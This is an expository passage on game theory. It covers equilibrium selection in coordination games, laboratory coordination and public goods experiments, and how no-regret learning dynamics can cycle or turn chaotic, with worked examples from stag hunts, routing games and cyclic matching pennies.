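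In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim apply both to stag hunts in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020). An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than the other equilibria do. In a symmetric two-action game like this one, it is risk-dominant if its action is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. The equilibrium in which both players choose stag is payoff-dominant. The one in which both choose hare is risk-dominant, because hare yields 3 on average against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action, while stag yields 2.

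The size of stag's basin of attraction is a more informative measure. It is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best reply. A hunter who switches to hare while the other hunts stag loses 1, and one who switches to stag while the other hunts hare loses 3, so the basin's size is 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4. Stag is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than 1/2.

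Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflict, so their theory predicts stag here. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight earlier experiments, three of which included a game with the same incentives as this one, apart from the units. That game was played by 110 people in eight sessions. By the eighth round, 56% of them chose stag, but the share in individual sessions ranged from 0% to 100%.

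Dal Bó and colleagues also had 70 students play 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Stag was risk-dominant in eight of the games, and by the last round a majority chose it in seven. In one game where stag was risk-dominant, the share choosing it rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Across games, more people chose stag when its basin of attraction was larger. But when other students played only one of these games per round, a far larger share chose stag, even in a game where hare was risk-dominant. The size of the basin is therefore useful for judging whether a change in payoffs will make the better equilibrium more likely, but much less useful for predicting what one group will do.

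### Stochastic stability: counting mistakes

Some theorists have tried to work out which equilibrium a population reaches by asking where it would spend its time if it played for ever and people occasionally made mistakes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed a finite population in which successful strategies spread while random "mutations" keep disturbing play. Peyton Young published a related model in the same year.

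In each round of a simplified version with ten hunters, every hunter works out the best reply to the share of the group that hunted stag in the previous round, then does the opposite by mistake with a small probability ε. Hunting stag is worthwhile only when at least 3/4 of the group does it, so it is the best reply only if at least eight of the ten hunted stag in the previous round.

Suppose everyone intends to hunt stag. Three mistakes in one round leave only seven stag hunters, and in the next round everyone intends to hunt hare. For small ε, the probability of three mistakes in one round is roughly 120ε³, because there are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten.

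Now suppose everyone intends to hunt hare. Eight people have to hunt stag by mistake in the same round before the group will switch, and the probability of that is roughly 45ε⁸.

With ε = 0.1, the group abandons stag after about 14 rounds on average and hare after about 2.7 million. In the long run it intends to hunt stag in only about five rounds in a million, and that share approaches zero as ε does. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero in this limit, so only hare is stochastically stable here. In a large population, the number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium is proportional to the size of its basin, so in symmetric games with two actions and two such equilibria the method selects the risk-dominant one.

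The same counting works with more than two equilibria. For each equilibrium, the analyst finds the set of transitions that leads to it from all the others with the fewest total mistakes. The equilibrium with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

There are two reasons for caution about using this method as a forecast. First, if ε is 0.01, ten hunters who start with stag will keep to it for nearly 9,000 rounds on average, so over any period a planner cares about, the starting point matters more than the long-run result. Second, the method assumes that mistakes are equally likely everywhere. Suppose people are more careful when the group is hunting stag, and make mistakes then with probability ε³ instead of ε. Three mistakes then have a probability of order ε⁹, which is smaller than ε⁸ when ε is small, so the method selects stag. The equilibrium it selects therefore depends on how people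 make mistakes as well as on the payoffs.

### Minimum-effort experiments

The best-known evidence of groups settling on a bad equilibrium comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Their game is a stag hunt with more players and more actions. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes the design and analyses the results. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

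0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort).

The table gives some of the possible earnings per round.

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same effort, a person who raises theirs by one level pays 10 cents more and gains nothing, and a person who lowers theirs by one level saves 10 cents but loses 20. There are therefore seven equilibria, one for each effort level that everyone could choose, and those with higher effort are better for everybody. A group of 15 earns $19.50 a round when all choose 7 and $10.50 when all choose 1.

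Players could not communicate, but the experimenters announced the lowest effort after every round. In the first round, 31% of people in the large groups chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. Over the following rounds, efforts fell towards the worst equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 1.

The experimenters also had people play in pairs, with the same payoff formula and a new partner each round. In the first round, 37% chose an effort of 7, not very different from the share in the large groups. But efforts then showed little or no trend, and the population moved towards equilibrium only very slowly.

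The larger the group, the more confident a player must be in each of the others to choose high effort. Suppose a player is deciding between effort levels 7 and 1 and believes that each of the others will independently choose 7 with probability q and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others do the same and $0.10 if anyone does not. Choosing 1 pays $0.70 for certain. Effort 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose it is at least 1/2. In a pair, that requires q to be at least 50%. In a group of 15, it requires q¹⁴ ≥ 1/2, so q has to be at least about 95%.

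Crawford tested several theories of equilibrium selection against these experiments and related ones. Harsanyi and Selten's theory predicted first-round choices in the large groups with 31% accuracy if payoff dominance had priority and 2% if it did not. The data better fitted a learning model in which people start out very unsure what others will do and their uncertainty shrinks to zero with experience. Early uncertainty pushes play in a direction that depends on the rules, and the group then locks in to an equilibrium. In models of stochastic stability, by contrast, people never stop making mistakes, and the starting point eventually stops mattering. To forecast which equilibrium a group will reach, it therefore helps to know how many people are involved, how much one person's choice can hurt the others, and what people do in the first few rounds.

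### The folk theorem: patience adds equilibria

Repetition can create a better equilibrium where a single round has none. Suppose Bill and Rose get new caps every day, and each values tomorrow's payoff at δ times today's, where δ is between 0 and 1. A higher δ means more patience. Both follow the rule "give until somebody keeps, then keep for ever". Giving every day is worth 2/(1 − δ) to each of them. Keeping today is worth 3 now and 1 on every later day, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Giving is at least as good if

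2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

So if they are patient enough, they can exchange caps every day at equilibrium, for a daily total of 4 instead of 2.

The folk theorem generalises this. If two players repeat a game, can see its payoffs and all past moves, and are patient enough, then any average payoffs they could obtain by some pattern of play are an equilibrium outcome, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold them down to.

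Bill and Rose can each guarantee 1 a day by keeping, so any feasible pattern in which both average more than 1 can be an equilibrium if they are patient enough. For example, both might give on three days out of five and only Bill on the other two. Bill then averages 1.2 and Rose 2.4. Bill accepts this because refusing would reduce him to 1 a day for good. Keeping every day also remains an equilibrium, however patient they are. Patience therefore widens the range of equilibrium totals from 2 alone to anything between 2 and 4, but gives no reason to expect one total over another.

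When a game is repeated, the worst equilibrium can also be worse if the players are patient. In the game of chicken, every Nash equilibrium of a single round gives the two players at least 9 in total. In repeated play, each player can hold the other to 2 per round by always daring. If both dare in three rounds out of five and both yield in the other two, each averages 2.4. That is more than 2, so sufficiently patient players could be stuck in this pattern, with a total of 4.8 per round. An equilibrium that is good for the players may also be bad for everyone else, as when firms keep prices high without any explicit agreement (tacit collusion).

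Risk dominance also helps narrow the range here. Suppose Bill and Rose consider only two strategies, the conditional rule above and keeping every day. With each day's payoff weighted by patience, δ, two conditional givers average 2 a day and two keepers average 1. When a conditional giver meets a keeper, the giver gets 0 once and then 1 for ever, which averages δ, while the keeper averages 3 − 2δ. For δ above 1/2, this is a stag hunt with conditional giving as stag. Against an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy, conditional giving does at least as well as keeping if 2 + δ ≥ (3 − 2δ) + 1, or δ ≥ 2/3. For δ between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation is an equilibrium, but keeping is risk-dominant.

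Dal Bó and colleagues report an analysis of how people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in fifteen articles. Where cooperation was not risk-dominant, it was uncommon and depended little on the size of its basin of attraction. Where it was risk-dominant, it was more common the larger its basin.

### Ways of reaching the better equilibrium

The simplest remedy is to let people talk. When experimenters let one player send a written signal before both choose, most pairs in stag hunts reach the better equilibrium, whereas without signals they generally end up at the risk-dominant one. In a prisoner's dilemma, players usually signal the cooperative move but rarely make it, because talk doesn't remove the temptation to cheat.

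Robert Aumann doubted that talk would always work, even in a stag hunt. If a hare hunter does better when the other person hunts stag, both hare hunters and stag hunters will promise to hunt stag, so the promise is uninformative. In the version above, hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other person does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. Tests of Aumann's objection have had mixed results. Related experiments show that charging people to enter the game can make their intentions more credible.

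In those experiments, nine people chose efforts from 1 to 7 and earned more when the group's median effort was higher and their own was close to it. Crawford reports that every group settled at the median of its own first round. All six groups playing the version that the experimenters later combined with an auction ended up at an inefficient equilibrium. It is therefore easier to intervene in the first round, before a convention has formed. Groups in another experiment could pay to show one another what they had chosen. Half of them escaped a bad convention when disclosure was cheap, but none did when it was expensive.

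The experimenters then auctioned the nine places among 18 people before each round. In all eight groups, bidders pushed the price to a level they could recover only if everyone chose 7, and within three to five rounds everyone did. Paying that much showed that a player expected the best equilibrium and meant to play for it. But the best equilibrium paid $1.30 and the next best $1.20, so a price above $1.20 left each player less than 10 cents a round. Most of the gain went to the auctioneer, and the auction maximised total welfare only if that revenue is counted.

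People who can't communicate may rely on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Thomas Schelling argued that strangers often coordinate this way, for instance by meeting at the most famous landmark. But Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that even tiny differences between the players' payoffs can cause large coordination failures. Focal points are therefore more dependable when nobody has a reason to prefer another option.

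A mediator can create a focal point by publicly recommending the best equilibrium. Nobody would gain by disobeying alone, but each person still has to be confident enough that the others will obey. The required probability, as above, is 3/4 for two stag hunters, and 95% for each of the others in a minimum-effort group of 15 choosing between 7 and 1. A recommendation from a source people distrust may therefore change nothing. A planner who cannot earn that trust could change the rules so that every equilibrium is a good one, which economists call full implementation.

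*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how a mediator might compute what to recommend. Its method looks for the joint plan under which groups of players would gain least, on average per member, by deviating together. At the hare equilibrium, two hunters who switched together would gain 1 each, while at the stag equilibrium no joint switch would benefit them, so the method favours stag. In the paper's stag hunt simulations, the method reached the better equilibrium while four standard no-regret learning rules all reached the worse one, though other researchers have designed learning rules that seek out the best equilibrium. The simulations show that a good recommendation can be computed in such a game, but not whether people would follow it.

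### Tolerating small temptations

In the prisoner's dilemma, no recommendation can help if players will deviate for any gain, however small. But people may not bother to deviate for a very small gain, or they may lose something by switching. Liu and colleagues calculate how much welfare is possible when players pass up gains up to a given size. They define the exploitability of a plan as the most that any one player could gain on average by switching to a fixed action. The exploitability welfare frontier is the highest total welfare possible at each level of exploitability ε. At ε = 0, it is the welfare of the best coarse correlated equilibrium.

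Their prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If the players tolerate no temptation to deviate, both defect and their total payoff is 0.4. Suppose instead that a coin flip decides which player cooperates and which defects. Each then expects 0.5, for a total of 1.0. A player who always defected would get a payoff of 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, for an average of 0.6, which is 0.1 more than from following the coin. Tolerating that temptation raises total welfare from 0.4 to 1.0, out of a maximum of 1.2.

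Gaining the remaining 0.2, from 1.0 to 1.2, requires a much larger ε, because both players must cooperate every time and each could then gain 0.4 by defecting. Mixing the three plans gives the whole frontier. Welfare is 0.4 + 6ε up to ε = 0.1, then rises by only 2/3 of a unit per unit of ε until it reaches 1.2 at ε = 0.4. A planner who could make people only slightly less willing to deviate would do better to have them take turns than to ask for constant cooperation.

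The 0.1 figure averages both results of the coin flip. A player who has just lost the flip knows that the other will defect, and could gain 0.2 by defecting too. The arrangement is therefore safer if players commit before the flip, or if they expect to meet often enough for the turns to even out.

Other games can have very different frontiers. In the stag hunt the frontier is flat, because the better equilibrium already gives the maximum welfare and players gain nothing by leaving it. Liu and colleagues prove that, with each player's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, tolerating a temptation of ε always makes at least a fraction ε of the optimal welfare available. For ε = 0.1 that guarantees only 10% of the optimum, compared with the 83% available in their prisoner's dilemma. Even at ε = 0, finding the frontier is NP-hard for congestion games and several other standard classes, so no fast general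 method exists unless P = NP. The calculation is more practical when each player's payoff depends on only a few others and those links form a nearly tree-like network.

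## Checking whether learning players settle, and what they receive if they do not

Predicting which equilibrium a population will reach is useful only if play settles at one. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley showed that it may not. He studied fictitious play, in which each player keeps choosing the best reply to the mix of actions the others have used so far. In one of his games, with two players and three actions each, fictitious play cycles through six outcomes forever instead of approaching the only Nash equilibrium. Before Shapley's result, many theorists had seen learning as the natural reason to expect equilibrium play, according to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026).

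If play keeps moving, people may receive much more or much less than they would at equilibrium.

### Which equilibria learners can find

Most people who learn to play a game know what they want, but not what the other players want or how those players learn. Game theorists call such learning uncoupled. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) describes a 2003 result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that every uncoupled learning process that withstands small disturbances fails to converge to some Nash equilibria. The difficulty of computing Nash equilibria is a separate obstacle to reaching them.

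An equilibrium is strict if any player who switched actions alone would do worse, as when Bill and Rose both keep their caps or both hunters go for stag. For several standard classes of learning rules, So and Ma report that play reliably returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance if and only if the equilibrium is strict. Nobody randomises at a strict equilibrium, because a player who randomises is indifferent between at least two actions. A game whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise, such as rock-paper-scissors, therefore needs closer examination before anyone uses the equilibrium as a forecast.

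### The welfare guarantee for no-regret learners

The smoothness bounds apply to the long-run average of no-regret play even if the play never settles. For example, a large population of drivers with affine travel times could change roads every day forever, and their average total travel time would still be at most 4/3 of the optimum if their average regret fell to zero.

No-regret learning also protects each player individually. Suppose a player has a mixed strategy that guarantees a payoff of v whatever the others do. Against the others' actual play, that strategy would have averaged at least v. The best single action in hindsight would have done at least as well, because the mixture's payoff is an average of the single actions' payoffs. A player with no regret therefore averages at least v in the long run. This protection is modest, and in an auction a seller who knows a bidder's learning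 rule can still exploit it.

These guarantees leave a wide range of possible outcomes. In the next game, learners do much better than at the equilibrium.

### A game in which learning beats equilibrium

Three players sit in a circle, and each chooses heads (H) or tails (T). A player's payoff depends only on their own choice and that of the player before them:

| | Previous player chooses H | Previous player chooses T |
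|---|---|---|
| **H** | 0 | 1 |
| **T** | 9 | 0 |

*Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, analyses this game with a general number M in place of the 9 and calls it Asymmetric Cyclic Matching Pennies.

Each player wants to choose differently from the previous player, but all three cannot do so at once, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. If the previous player chooses H with probability x, the expected payoff is 1 − x for H and 9x for T. These are equal when x = 1/10, so in the only equilibrium each player chooses H with probability 1/10 and has an expected payoff of 0.9, for a total of 2.7.

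This total is low because the players usually make the same choice. If all three match, nobody gets anything. In each of the other six combinations, one player gets 9, one gets 1 and one gets 0, for a total of 10. At equilibrium, all three choose T with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and all three choose H with probability 0.001, so the total is 10 only 27% of the time.

Now suppose that the players start from H, T, T and take turns to switch whenever they would gain. Player 3 matches player 2 and gets nothing, so player 3 switches to H. Player 1 now matches player 3 and switches to T, and so on:

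HTT → HTH → TTH → THH → THT → HHT → HTT.

At each step, the player with nothing gains 1 or 9 by switching, and the next player in the circle becomes the one with nothing. The other two would lose by switching. Play therefore never reaches a point where all three match, and the total stays at 10.

Players who switch completely and look only one step ahead are a crude model of learning. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the good result would survive a more gradual rule, so they studied replicator dynamics. Under this rule, an action's share grows when it pays more than the player's current average. It is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. If xᵢ is the probability that player i chooses H, it changes at the rate

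xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)(1 − 10xᵢ₋₁).

So player i moves towards H when the previous player chooses it less than a tenth of the time, and towards T otherwise.

The equilibrium is unstable under this rule. If player 1 chooses H slightly too often, player 2 shifts towards T, player 3 then shifts towards H, and player 1 shifts towards T, but this correction comes late and overshoots. Near the equilibrium, the differences between the players' probabilities rotate around the circle and grow roughly in proportion to e^(0.45t), where t is time. A deviation dies away only if all three players share it.

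Kleinberg and colleagues then followed play all the way to the cycle. They first proved that whenever total welfare W is at or below 2.7, it rises, unless play is exactly at the equilibrium. Above 2.7, welfare may temporarily fall, so they tracked another quantity, P, the product of xᵢ⁹(1 − xᵢ) over the three players. It changes at the rate

10 · P · (2.7 − W),

so it shrinks whenever welfare is above the equilibrium level. P approaches zero, which means that play moves towards the edge of the range of possible strategies, where at least one player has nearly stopped randomising. A longer argument shows that play then approaches the cycle of six combinations, and total welfare approaches 10.

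The proof requires that M is at least 7, that every player begins with some chance of choosing each action, and that the three initial probabilities are not all equal. Players who start with identical probabilities always change them by the same amount, so they stay identical and converge to the equilibrium, with a total of 2.7. People are unlikely to start with exactly equal probabilities, but three copies of a program with the same default settings could easily do so. They would then separate only if the payoffs they observed varied randomly.

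The players do not share the gain evenly at any one time. As play gets closer to the cycle, each stage in which one player collects the 9 lasts about ten times as long as the stage before. At the end of a stage, the player who collected the 9 has averaged about 8.2 since play began. The other two have averaged about 0.9 each, which is what they would have received at the equilibrium and the most that each can guarantee alone. If players always kept a small minimum probability of choosing each action, the stages would stop lengthening and the players would share the 9 more evenly.

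In terms of the three-part welfare gap, the best equilibrium falls 7.3 short of the optimum, and the players recover all of that shortfall in actual play. The difference grows with M, because the equilibrium total stays below 3 while the cycle yields M + 1. A mediator could also achieve a total of 10 by picking one player at random to choose H and telling the other two to choose T. This is a correlated equilibrium, so the looser equilibrium concepts include outcomes as good as the cycle.

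### Sink equilibria

The cycle in this game is a sink equilibrium, a concept that Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced for play that does not settle. It is defined on a graph whose nodes are the combinations of the players' pure strategies. An arrow runs from one combination to another if they differ in one player's action and that player would not lose by switching. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations in which every member can be reached from every other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out of the set.

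A strict equilibrium is a sink with one member. In the three-player game, every arrow from HHH and TTT leads into the six-combination cycle, and none leads back, so the cycle is the only sink. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, and finding a game's sink equilibria requires knowing only how each player ranks the outcomes.

Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that replicator dynamics converge from nearby starting points to any sink equilibrium that consists of a single cycle, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. The cycle in cyclic matching pennies is therefore stable even when M is below 7. Kleinberg and colleagues needed the larger M for their stronger result, which covers nearly all starting points. Biggar and Papadimitriou also give an efficient test of whether a particular repeating sequence of play is stable. The test gives the same answer for replicator dynamics and for a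 continuous form of fictitious play, so an analyst can use it without knowing which of these two rules people follow.

The ratio between the optimum and the worst sink equilibrium is the price of sinking. It is 1 in cyclic matching pennies, where the optimum is 3.7 times the equilibrium total. But Goemans and colleagues also found games in which every Nash equilibrium is optimal and the price of sinking is very large. Checking the sinks can therefore raise or lower a welfare forecast. If a sink contains combinations with very different totals, the analyst gets only a range of possible welfare, because the arrows do not determine how much time play spends at each combination. Narrowing that range requires a model of learning.

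### A game in which learning does worse than equilibrium

Suppose a large population of drivers chooses each day between two identical roads. If a share x of the drivers use a road, the trip on it takes x hours. At equilibrium, half of them use each road and every trip takes 30 minutes. This split also minimizes the average travel time, so the price of anarchy is 1.

Now suppose that all the drivers use the first road on Monday, see that the second was empty, and all switch to it on Tuesday. On Wednesday they all switch back. Each road still carries half of the traffic on average, exactly as at equilibrium, but every trip takes an hour. The loss is greater on roads where congestion has a sharper effect:

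| Hours taken with a share x of drivers | Trip at equilibrium | Trip when everyone switches daily | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| x⁴ | 1/16 | 1 | 16 |
| x¹⁰ | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

For travel times of x^p, the ratio is 2^p, which is 1,024 at p = 10. By comparison, the worst equilibrium on any network with degree-10 polynomial travel times has a total travel time only about 3.5 times the optimum.

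Drivers do not have to behave this mechanically to end up in such a pattern. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, analysed drivers who use multiplicative weights with a fixed step size. The step size determines how strongly a driver reacts to a difference in travel time. If x is the share of drivers on the first road and b is its share at equilibrium, then each day the odds of choosing the first road, x/(1 − x), change by a factor of

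e^(−A(x − b)).

The number A is roughly the step size times the number of drivers times the sum of the slowdowns that one additional driver causes on each of the two roads. It therefore rises if drivers react more strongly or if there are more of them.

With two identical roads, b = 1/2. If 60% of drivers start on the first road and A = 4, the share on that road falls to 50.1% the next day, and traffic has practically settled. If A = 20, the share goes from 60% to 17%, then 99%, then 1%. It eventually alternates between 99.3% and 0.7%, and the average trip takes 1.97 times as long as at equilibrium.

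The two cases differ because of overshooting. When the share is slightly above b, the excess on the next day is about 1 − A·b(1 − b) times as large. If A·b(1 − b) is more than 2, this multiplier is below −1, so the correction creates a larger error on the other side of b. For identical roads, traffic becomes unstable when A exceeds 8. Chotibut and colleagues call such a limit the network's carrying capacity, because enough traffic will exceed it for any fixed step size.

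The average share on each road still equals its equilibrium share. Each day the logarithm of the odds changes by −A(x − b). Over many days these changes add up to the difference between the last value and the first. That difference stays bounded, because traffic never gets arbitrarily close to using only one road. Divided by the number of days, it goes to zero, so the average of x − b does too. Someone who compared only average flows with the equilibrium would find a perfect match. The loss depends on how much the flows vary:

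average cost / optimal cost = 1 + (variance of x) / [b(1 − b)].

A share that averages b has a variance of at most b(1 − b), so two roads of this kind can at most double the cost.

### Chaos on unequal roads

When the equilibrium split is not half and half, traffic behaves in more complicated ways as A increases. In an example from Chotibut and colleagues, one road has 70% of the traffic at equilibrium. Traffic settles when A is low. As A increases, it alternates between two splits, then repeats every four days, and eventually never repeats.

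They proved that chaos appears at a high enough A for every uneven split. The main step is to show that some starting point leads to a pattern that repeats every three days. By a theorem of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, a process of this kind with a three-day cycle also has cycles of every other length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close but always separate again. The number of distinguishable traffic histories grows exponentially with their length. So the flow on a particular day may be practically unpredictable, even though the average flow is exactly predictable.

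Piliouras and colleagues extended these results in 2026. They proved that with two identical roads and travel times of x^p, traffic under multiplicative weights settles into a two-day alternation once A is large enough, and that the cost ratio approaches 2^p as A grows. Instability begins when the step size multiplied by the equilibrium travel time exceeds 2/p, so drivers must adjust in smaller steps to stay stable on roads with sharper congestion. They also found chaos on two unequal roads when drivers use projected gradient descent, another standard learning rule, so the instability is not specific to multiplicative weights.

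Chaos does not always reduce welfare. Piliouras and colleagues also constructed a game with six players and two actions each, in which replicator dynamics are chaotic but average regret over time T shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The players also have no swap regret, so the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, and each player's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium strategy.

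The six players in this example form three pairs, and the chaos lasts only if both members of each pair start with exactly the same probabilities. In ten simulations where these probabilities differed by about 0.00001, the paired players drifted apart and play ended up in various repeating cycles.

### Regret and step size

The no-regret guarantee does not apply to the drivers who switch every day, because their regret is half an hour a day and never shrinks. A driver who always stayed on the first road would find it full on half of the days and empty on the other half. With travel times of x hours, that driver would average half an hour instead of an hour. The regret is the same for travel times of x^p hours, because a full road still takes an hour and an empty one takes no time.

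If two identical roads have travel times of x and each carries half of the traffic on average, the average trip takes exactly the equilibrium time plus the average regret. Here that is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 hour. For learners with this much regret, the general formula from the smoothness argument gives an upper limit of (1/2 + 1/2)/(3/4) = 1⅓ hours, so the actual time is within the limit.

Multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule only if the steps are small enough for the costs involved and become smaller as play goes on. Chotibut and colleagues give the standard bound for a player with K actions, costs of at most M per round, and a step size of 1/√T over T rounds. Average regret is then below

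(M + 1) · √(ln K / T).

Suppose a driver has two roads and the worst possible jam lasts 100 minutes. The bound guarantees an average regret of less than one minute only once T reaches about 7,070 days, or 19 years. Regret may fall much faster in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Researchers often rescale costs so that the largest is 1, which makes the bound look better without changing how long a driver has to wait.

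Growing traffic can also cancel the effect of smaller steps. If drivers reduce their step size in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of days so far, and traffic grows in proportion to √t, then A never falls. Chotibut and colleagues show that traffic can then stay chaotic forever.

They also cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan, in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights failed to settle and did worse than naive greedy selection, as did a variant for devices that observe only the network they use. Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan blamed the variant's poor performance mainly on how slowly it stabilises.

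A planner who knew the exact traffic and travel times could calculate a step size that makes route choices settle quickly. Piliouras and colleagues object that individual drivers lack this information and will not coordinate their step sizes. However, the model assumes that every driver reacts to the same news every day. If only a small share of drivers reconsidered their route on a given day, the population would adjust more slowly, much as if the step size were smaller. Whether a real road network is close to instability therefore depends on how many people change route after a bad day, which a traffic survey could measure.

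### The dispute over worst-case bounds

Piliouras and colleagues argue that worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Their main example is the three-player game that shows the 5/2 bound for congestion games is exact. At its bad equilibrium, each player uses their set of three resources instead of their pair, and no player would gain or lose by switching alone.

Suppose the other two players use their pairs with probabilities q and r. The set of three then costs a player q + r more than the pair, so the pair is strictly better unless both of the others are certain to use their sets of three, in which case the two options cost the same. Learners who start with some chance of each action will therefore all move towards their pairs, and the cost ratio will approach 1 instead of 5/2.

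We can also see this from the game's potential, which falls whenever a player saves by switching, as it did with the shared pipes. The bad equilibrium is at the potential's maximum, so learning leads away from it.

A second standard example of the 5/2 bound has four players. Its bad equilibrium is a saddle point, and play that comes close can stay near it for a long time before moving to the best equilibrium. Both examples depend on players being exactly indifferent at the bad equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues argue that a small change in costs could make the bad equilibrium strict, but only a negligible share of starting points would then lead to it.

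Other bad equilibria attract a substantial share of starting points. In the earlier two-player game, each player's cost is 1 at one equilibrium and w at the other. When w is 2, replicator dynamics lead to the better equilibrium from 73.6% of starting points and to the worse one from 26.4%. If every starting point is equally likely, the expected cost is 1.26 times the optimum. This average is a better forecast than the worst case if people learn this way and their starting points are evenly spread. The stag hunt experiments suggest that groups' starting points are less evenly spread and harder to predict.

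So and Ma reach a related conclusion about mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. They call a mixed equilibrium uniformly stable if, roughly, small departures from it do not grow under any of a broad class of uncoupled learning rules. If this holds throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, players who start close enough can learn it by gradually moving towards slightly randomised best replies, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T. They also prove that no joint change of strategies near such an equilibrium would benefit everyone, counting only the part of each player's payoff that depends on their own action.

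The two people who each toss a coin to choose between two identical machines would both have shorter delays if one leaned towards the first machine and the other towards the second. The coin-tossing equilibrium is therefore not uniformly stable, and learners tend to drift away from it until each uses a different machine. In ordinary two-player matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no joint change helps both, and players can learn the equilibrium.

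The restriction to payoffs that depend on a player's own action matters a great deal for welfare, because a mixed equilibrium that people can learn may still be bad for everyone. Suppose each player in matching pennies wins or loses 1 in each round, and also loses 5 whenever the other chooses heads. Neither player can affect their own extra loss, so they learn as before, still randomise evenly, and lose 2.5 a round on average. Both would be better off if they always chose tails, since one would win 1 a round and the other would lose only 1.

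Another objection is that no-regret play can be plainly foolish. Piliouras and colleagues describe two players who share two machines, each with a delay equal to its number of users. Each player can also pay a pointless fee of, say, 0.4. Suppose they always use different machines, swap every day, and always pay the fee. Each player's delay and fee then add up to 1.4 a day. A player who always used the same machine without paying the fee would share it on half of the days, for an average delay of 1.5. So neither player has any regret, and the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though paying the fee is always worse than not paying it.

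Learning algorithms can produce this pattern. Each player's algorithm follows a two-day script as long as the observed costs match those it expects, and otherwise switches permanently to a standard no-regret rule. It therefore has no regret in the long run against any opponent. A stricter test, for swap regret, would detect the mistake, because both players would have done better by skipping the fee whenever they paid it.

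These examples make the bounds less useful as forecasts, but the bounds still hold as guarantees. The two players who pay the fee have a total cost of 2.8, and the optimum is 2, so the ratio is 1.4, well below the bound of 5/2. A planner often doesn't know which learning rules people or their software use, and a result about replicator dynamics may not apply to them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that some contrived no-regret algorithms can lead players to any correlated equilibrium of a game, including the worst. A bound for all no-regret rules has to cover these algorithms, so it is pessimistic about ordinary ones. That caution is useful if a firm with its own interests supplies the software.

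The routing results are a more serious problem for anyone who applies the guarantee without checking regret. An analyst can check regret from a record of play that includes the payoffs unused actions would have given. In the traffic example, this means recording the travel times on both roads every day. If regret averages 0.01 hours, the smoothness bound limits the average trip to 0.68 hours, compared with 0.5 at the optimum, however erratic the traffic looks. At A = 20, regret is 0.49 hours and the limit is 1.31 hours, which is uninformative because no trip on these roads can take more than an hour.

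## Measuring what people receive in experiments and in the field

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so anyone can calculate the equilibrium and the optimum and compare them with what participants earned. Outside the laboratory, an analyst first has to work out what people want. But even in a laboratory, the experimenter controls only the money. Participants may also care about fairness or about one another, and those preferences affect how they play.

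### Public goods experiments

In a public goods experiment, each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among the members. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used groups of four, gave each person 20 tokens a round, and set the multiplier at 1.6. Each token contributed therefore returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens overall and the other three gained 1.2 between them.

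A player who cares only about their own earnings contributes nothing, whatever the others do. In the resulting equilibrium, no one contributes and each player earns 20 tokens a round. Each would earn 32 if everyone contributed everything.

People in such experiments usually start by contributing 40% to 60% of their tokens and contribute less in later rounds. In Fehr and Gächter's groups that stayed together for ten rounds, contributions averaged about 7.5 tokens and fell to less than a fifth of the endowment by the last round. Average earnings were therefore about 20 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 24.5 tokens, which is 4.5 more than at equilibrium. Full cooperation would have added 12 tokens.

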